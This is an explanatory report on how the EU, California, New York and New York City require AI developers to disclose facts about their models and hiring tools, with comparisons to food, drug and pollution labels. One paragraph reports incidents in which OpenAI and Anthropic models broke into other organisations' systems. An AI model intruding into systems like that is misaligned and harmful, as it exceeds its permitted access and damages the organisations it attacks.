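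Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who receives each item. The last column of this table adds what the public summary must contain.

| Item | AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models | National regulators | Businesses building on the model | Public |
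|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range | No duty |
| Computing power used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No duty | No duty |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No duty | No duty |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No duty | Broad ranges |
| Kinds of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
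| Intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No duty |
| Main steps of training | Yes | Yes | No duty | No duty |

Computing power is one of the facts developers guard most closely, but here regulators can get a nearly exact figure while competitors get nothing. Because regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, a developer can't cite competition as a reason to withhold the figure from them.

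The form has no field for test results. Article 53 requires them in the technical documentation, and developers of systemic-risk models report theirs to the AI Office under another chapter of the Code. But a small firm that builds on an ordinary model can receive a complete form and still not know how well the model works. If the firm needs more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, it can ask the developer. A developer that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days, according to the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation.

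The public summary follows a six-page template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. It covers public and private datasets, websites the developer scraped, users' data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Developers must also explain how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains that developers can give less detail about licensed data and must post the summary by the day the model goes on sale in the EU.

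### What developers have published so far

The summary became compulsory for new models on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines until a year later. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three signatories of the Code, including Google, had released new models without a summary. The Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March 2026 that no leading developer had published one yet.

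Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin have been searching for these documents. The first count comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The others come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

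| Date | Summaries found | Models that seemed to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5, none from a major developer | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Most large developers published only when fines were close, so the threat of fines seems to have mattered more than the duty to publish. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published too. The gap in disclosure hasn't closed, though, because developers keep releasing models, and some of the 80 summaries cover old models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, that don't need one until August 2027.

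The law has changed which developers disclose. xAI and Midjourney tied for last in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and both have now published summaries. IBM and Writer took the top two places, but the lab found no summary for any of their recent models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. It may have missed some because developers often put them in obscure places, such as the general help page about the AI Act where OpenAI put its summary.

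The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as copyright holders. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness. Of the 64 graded so far, 11 got a B+ or better, all from Adobe, Bria AI, Domyn, Hugging Face, OpenLLM France, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Several of these developers promote their models as trained on licensed or open data, which fits the idea that fear of lawsuits keeps other developers vague. But most of the seven also have smaller models and fewer secrets to protect, which could also explain their better grades.

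Vague summaries can be hard to penalise. The template has a field for the websites that developers copied, but no developer had named them by August. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. A developer can fill in every field this way and still be listed as compliant in a count of published summaries.

#### Questions from the AI Office

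The AI Office treats informal discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but the office can also order a developer to withdraw a model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, and describes them as a step before any formal investigation.

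OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions from the EU AI Office about the incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. In November, it asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

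Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer for answering these requests with incomplete or misleading information, a penalty that voluntary system cards lack. But the threat works only if someone can tell that an answer is misleading. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

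### American laws

California's SB 53 comes closest to a legal duty to publish a system card. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer can publish all of this in a system card.

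SB 53 deals with missing and late documents better than with missing details. A covered developer must publish the report by the time it releases the model, so it can no longer lawfully delay the model card unless it publishes the required facts elsewhere. But the law doesn't list compulsory tests or require developers to say how many attempts a score took. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 without a model card eight months after the law took effect. This doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the company could have published the required facts in another document.

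Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every quarter. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what those developers should disclose about internal use. Two companies could both comply yet give regulators reports that are hard to compare.

AB 2013 applies to far more developers because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It requires them to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released since 2022, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. A few uses, such as national security, are exempt. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces AB 2013 and the EU's training summary partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts" for data.

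Negotiations brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53 before the governor signed it in December 2025. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and that New York creates a new state office to oversee developers.

Congress has passed no equivalent. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The federal government already has a framework for evaluating advanced models before release but hasn't published it, so the public can't tell what standard a model has met. When the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records, it received 132 pages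 with nearly everything of substance blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required disclosure about AI for longer, under Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use software to score or rank job candidates have needed an independent auditor to check it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post the results on their website and tell applicants about the software.

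For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in late 2023, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. Together, the students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, because it covers software only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its software does. Two employers could use the same product and reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

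If 50 of the 391 employers used software the law covered, then 32 of the 373 silent employers, or 9%, would owe the public an audit. If 250 used such software, the figure would be 232, or 62%. The students' findings fit both possibilities. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Sellers with bad news similarly hide among sellers with no news in Dye's model of disclosure, but here the law itself makes this possible.

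Auditors compare each group's success rate with that of the most successful group, and American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some of their clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

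An employer with a bad audit has good reason to keep it private. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking New York City's law could cost at most $547,500 a year, while publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. The city has also been slow to punish employers that don't publish their audits. In December 2025 the state's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, won't apply until December 2027.

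Laws on AI models leave similar room for argument. OpenAI published a training summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if Luna is the base for Sol, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned in 2025 that developers might call a new version an update to an old model and so keep the old model's later deadline.

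Wright and colleagues recommend defining a law's scope by what the system does, and requiring companies to file reports in one place and one format. For AI models, a regulator could publish a list of every model the law covers, with the date its documents are due. An entry still empty after that date would be evidence of a breach.

### Where a model differs from a labelled product

AI models are harder to label than packaged food in several ways, and even a law with a clear scope would have to deal with them. Regulators of other products have already faced most of these difficulties.

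#### No agreed unit of measurement

Unlike salt content on a food label, risk ratings in system cards have no fixed unit. The AI Act does let the Commission standardize some inputs, by prescribing how developers calculate the computing power and energy used in training. Until the Commission does so, developers describe their own methods in the documentation form. The Act doesn't mention a similar power for test scores or levels of risk.

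A unit of measurement can be invented and still be useful. Octane ratings measure how well petrol resists knocking, which is fuel igniting too early in an engine. A laboratory runs the petrol in a standard engine and compares it with mixtures of two reference chemicals. Petrol rated 95 performs like a mixture containing 95% of the more knock-resistant chemical. A regulator could similarly choose an open-weight model as a reference, since its developer can't alter copies that others already hold. Developers could then report on a model card that a new model made half as many errors as the reference model on the same questions.

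This would work for attributes that testers can score reliably, such as errors in medical answers. It wouldn't work as well for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, which depends on the person's skills and what else they can get. A model can also be safer than the reference in one respect and more dangerous in another. A single number for overall safety would hide that, so a card would need several numbers.

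#### Tests that wear out

A test saturates when most models answer nearly all of it correctly. Two models that score 98% and 99% on 500 questions differ by five answers, which could easily be chance. Charnock and colleagues note that even RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two difficult tests of research and programming skills, may be approaching saturation for the most capable models.

The EU's energy label for appliances saturated too. Manufacturers improved their products so much that the EU had to add grades above A, up to A+++, and shoppers could no longer tell that an A+ fridge was one of the less efficient ones on sale. In 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G and left the top grade almost empty. Its rules now call for a review once 30% of the products sold in a category earn an A and further improvement is likely. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, so that developers would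 know in advance when a test was due for replacement.

The fridge label also showed electricity use in kilowatt-hours, so shoppers could still compare products when the letters changed. Scores on a new AI test can't be compared with scores on the old one unless someone runs old and new models on both, and the new test may need replacing after a year instead of a decade.

Saturation does less harm to some safety tests. If every model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the test no longer shows which developer is best, but it will still identify any later model that fails. Customers can ignore the result while it is the same on every card and need to consider it only when one card differs.

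#### A product that changes after release

A packaged lasagna stays the same after it leaves the factory, but developers update AI models after release, and other companies retrain them on new data or connect them to tools. The Code requires signatories to update their documentation when the facts change and to keep old versions for ten years. A company that modifies a model enough to become legally responsible for it has to document only its own changes.

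The rules for medicines and chemicals offer precedents for both problems. A drug company that changes how it makes a medicine must tell the regulator, and must wait for approval if the change could affect safety. Chemical suppliers in Europe give industrial customers a safety data sheet with 16 fixed sections. If a supplier learns of a new hazard, it must send a revised sheet to everyone who bought the chemical in the past 12 months. A company that mixes the chemical into a hazardous product writes a sheet for the mixture.

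AI developers could notify business customers in the same way. Working out what a modification does is harder. A chemist can often calculate a mixture's hazards from its ingredients and their concentrations, but a small amount of retraining can remove many of a model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines generally treat the company that retrains a model as its new developer only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, yet a modification that uses far less can be dangerous. A better rule would depend on how the model's behaviour had changed, though somebody would have to test the modified model to find out.

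#### Harm to people who aren't customers

Many of an AI model's risks fall on people who didn't choose it, whereas the salt in a lasagna mostly harms the person who eats it. Employers buy hiring software, for example, but its errors harm job applicants. A label can't create much market pressure to reduce a risk when the people exposed to it aren't the ones buying the product.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of Wan and colleagues' index, which fits weak pressure from customers. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. They don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about.

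Pollution reporting is the closest precedent for AI disclosure laws. After a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the United States began requiring factories to publish how much of each listed chemical they released. Neighbours can't influence a factory by refusing to buy its products, but they can complain to officials, and journalists can rank the worst polluters. Reported releases fell by almost half in about a decade.

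Not all of that fall was real. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with data from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always appear in the monitor readings. Wright and colleagues cite this work as a warning about laws that rely on companies' own measurements. Disclosure to people other than customers can still work, but they need somewhere to complain and an independent way to check the figures. The AI Office has opened a public complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, but it has no independent check comparable to a network of air monitors.

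#### Details that could help someone do harm

Unlike the calorie count on a food label, some details of a model's safeguards could help an attacker. SB 53 lets developers redact such details if they describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

The United States faced this choice with chemical plants. A 1990 law required thousands of plants to describe their worst possible accident, including how many people it could affect. When the government prepared to put the descriptions online, security officials objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets. In 1999 Congress restricted access. The public can still read the descriptions in government reading rooms and take notes, but can't make copies.

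This difficulty is the weakest reason for giving up on AI disclosure, because very little of what developers omit is dangerous, and developers can give the dangerous part only to regulators. Outsiders then can't judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The secrecy can extend even to the standard for judging models, as it does in the heavily redacted American evaluation framework.

#### Few sellers, each with its own format

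Thousands of companies sell packaged food, so a shopper who dislikes one label can pick another product. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each has its own style of system card. With so few competitors, a developer has less reason to worry about losing customers over what it discloses.

A small market makes a regulator's job easier. The FDA could never read the laboratory records behind every food label, but a modest team could read every system card and question the people who wrote it. Drug labels are a closer comparison than food labels. Only one company makes a new drug at first, so doctors can't always choose another brand with a better label. The FDA examines the trial results and approves the label's wording before the drug goes on sale.

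A common format is also easier to impose on ten companies than on ten thousand. Important warnings on American drug labels used to be buried in pages of small print. In 2006 the FDA required labels for new drugs to use fixed headings and open with about half a page of highlights. Companies listed on American stock exchanges file annual accounts under standard headings, with tags that let software compare the figures. A law could require system cards to open with highlights and use standard headings and tags, without shortening the full document.

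The EU's training summary already has a common template, but in its first year, summaries from developers who used it still varied in detail and left out important information. Google used one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that revealed important differences between related models. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which edition. The archive changes over time, so a publisher still couldn't find out whether its articles were in the training data.
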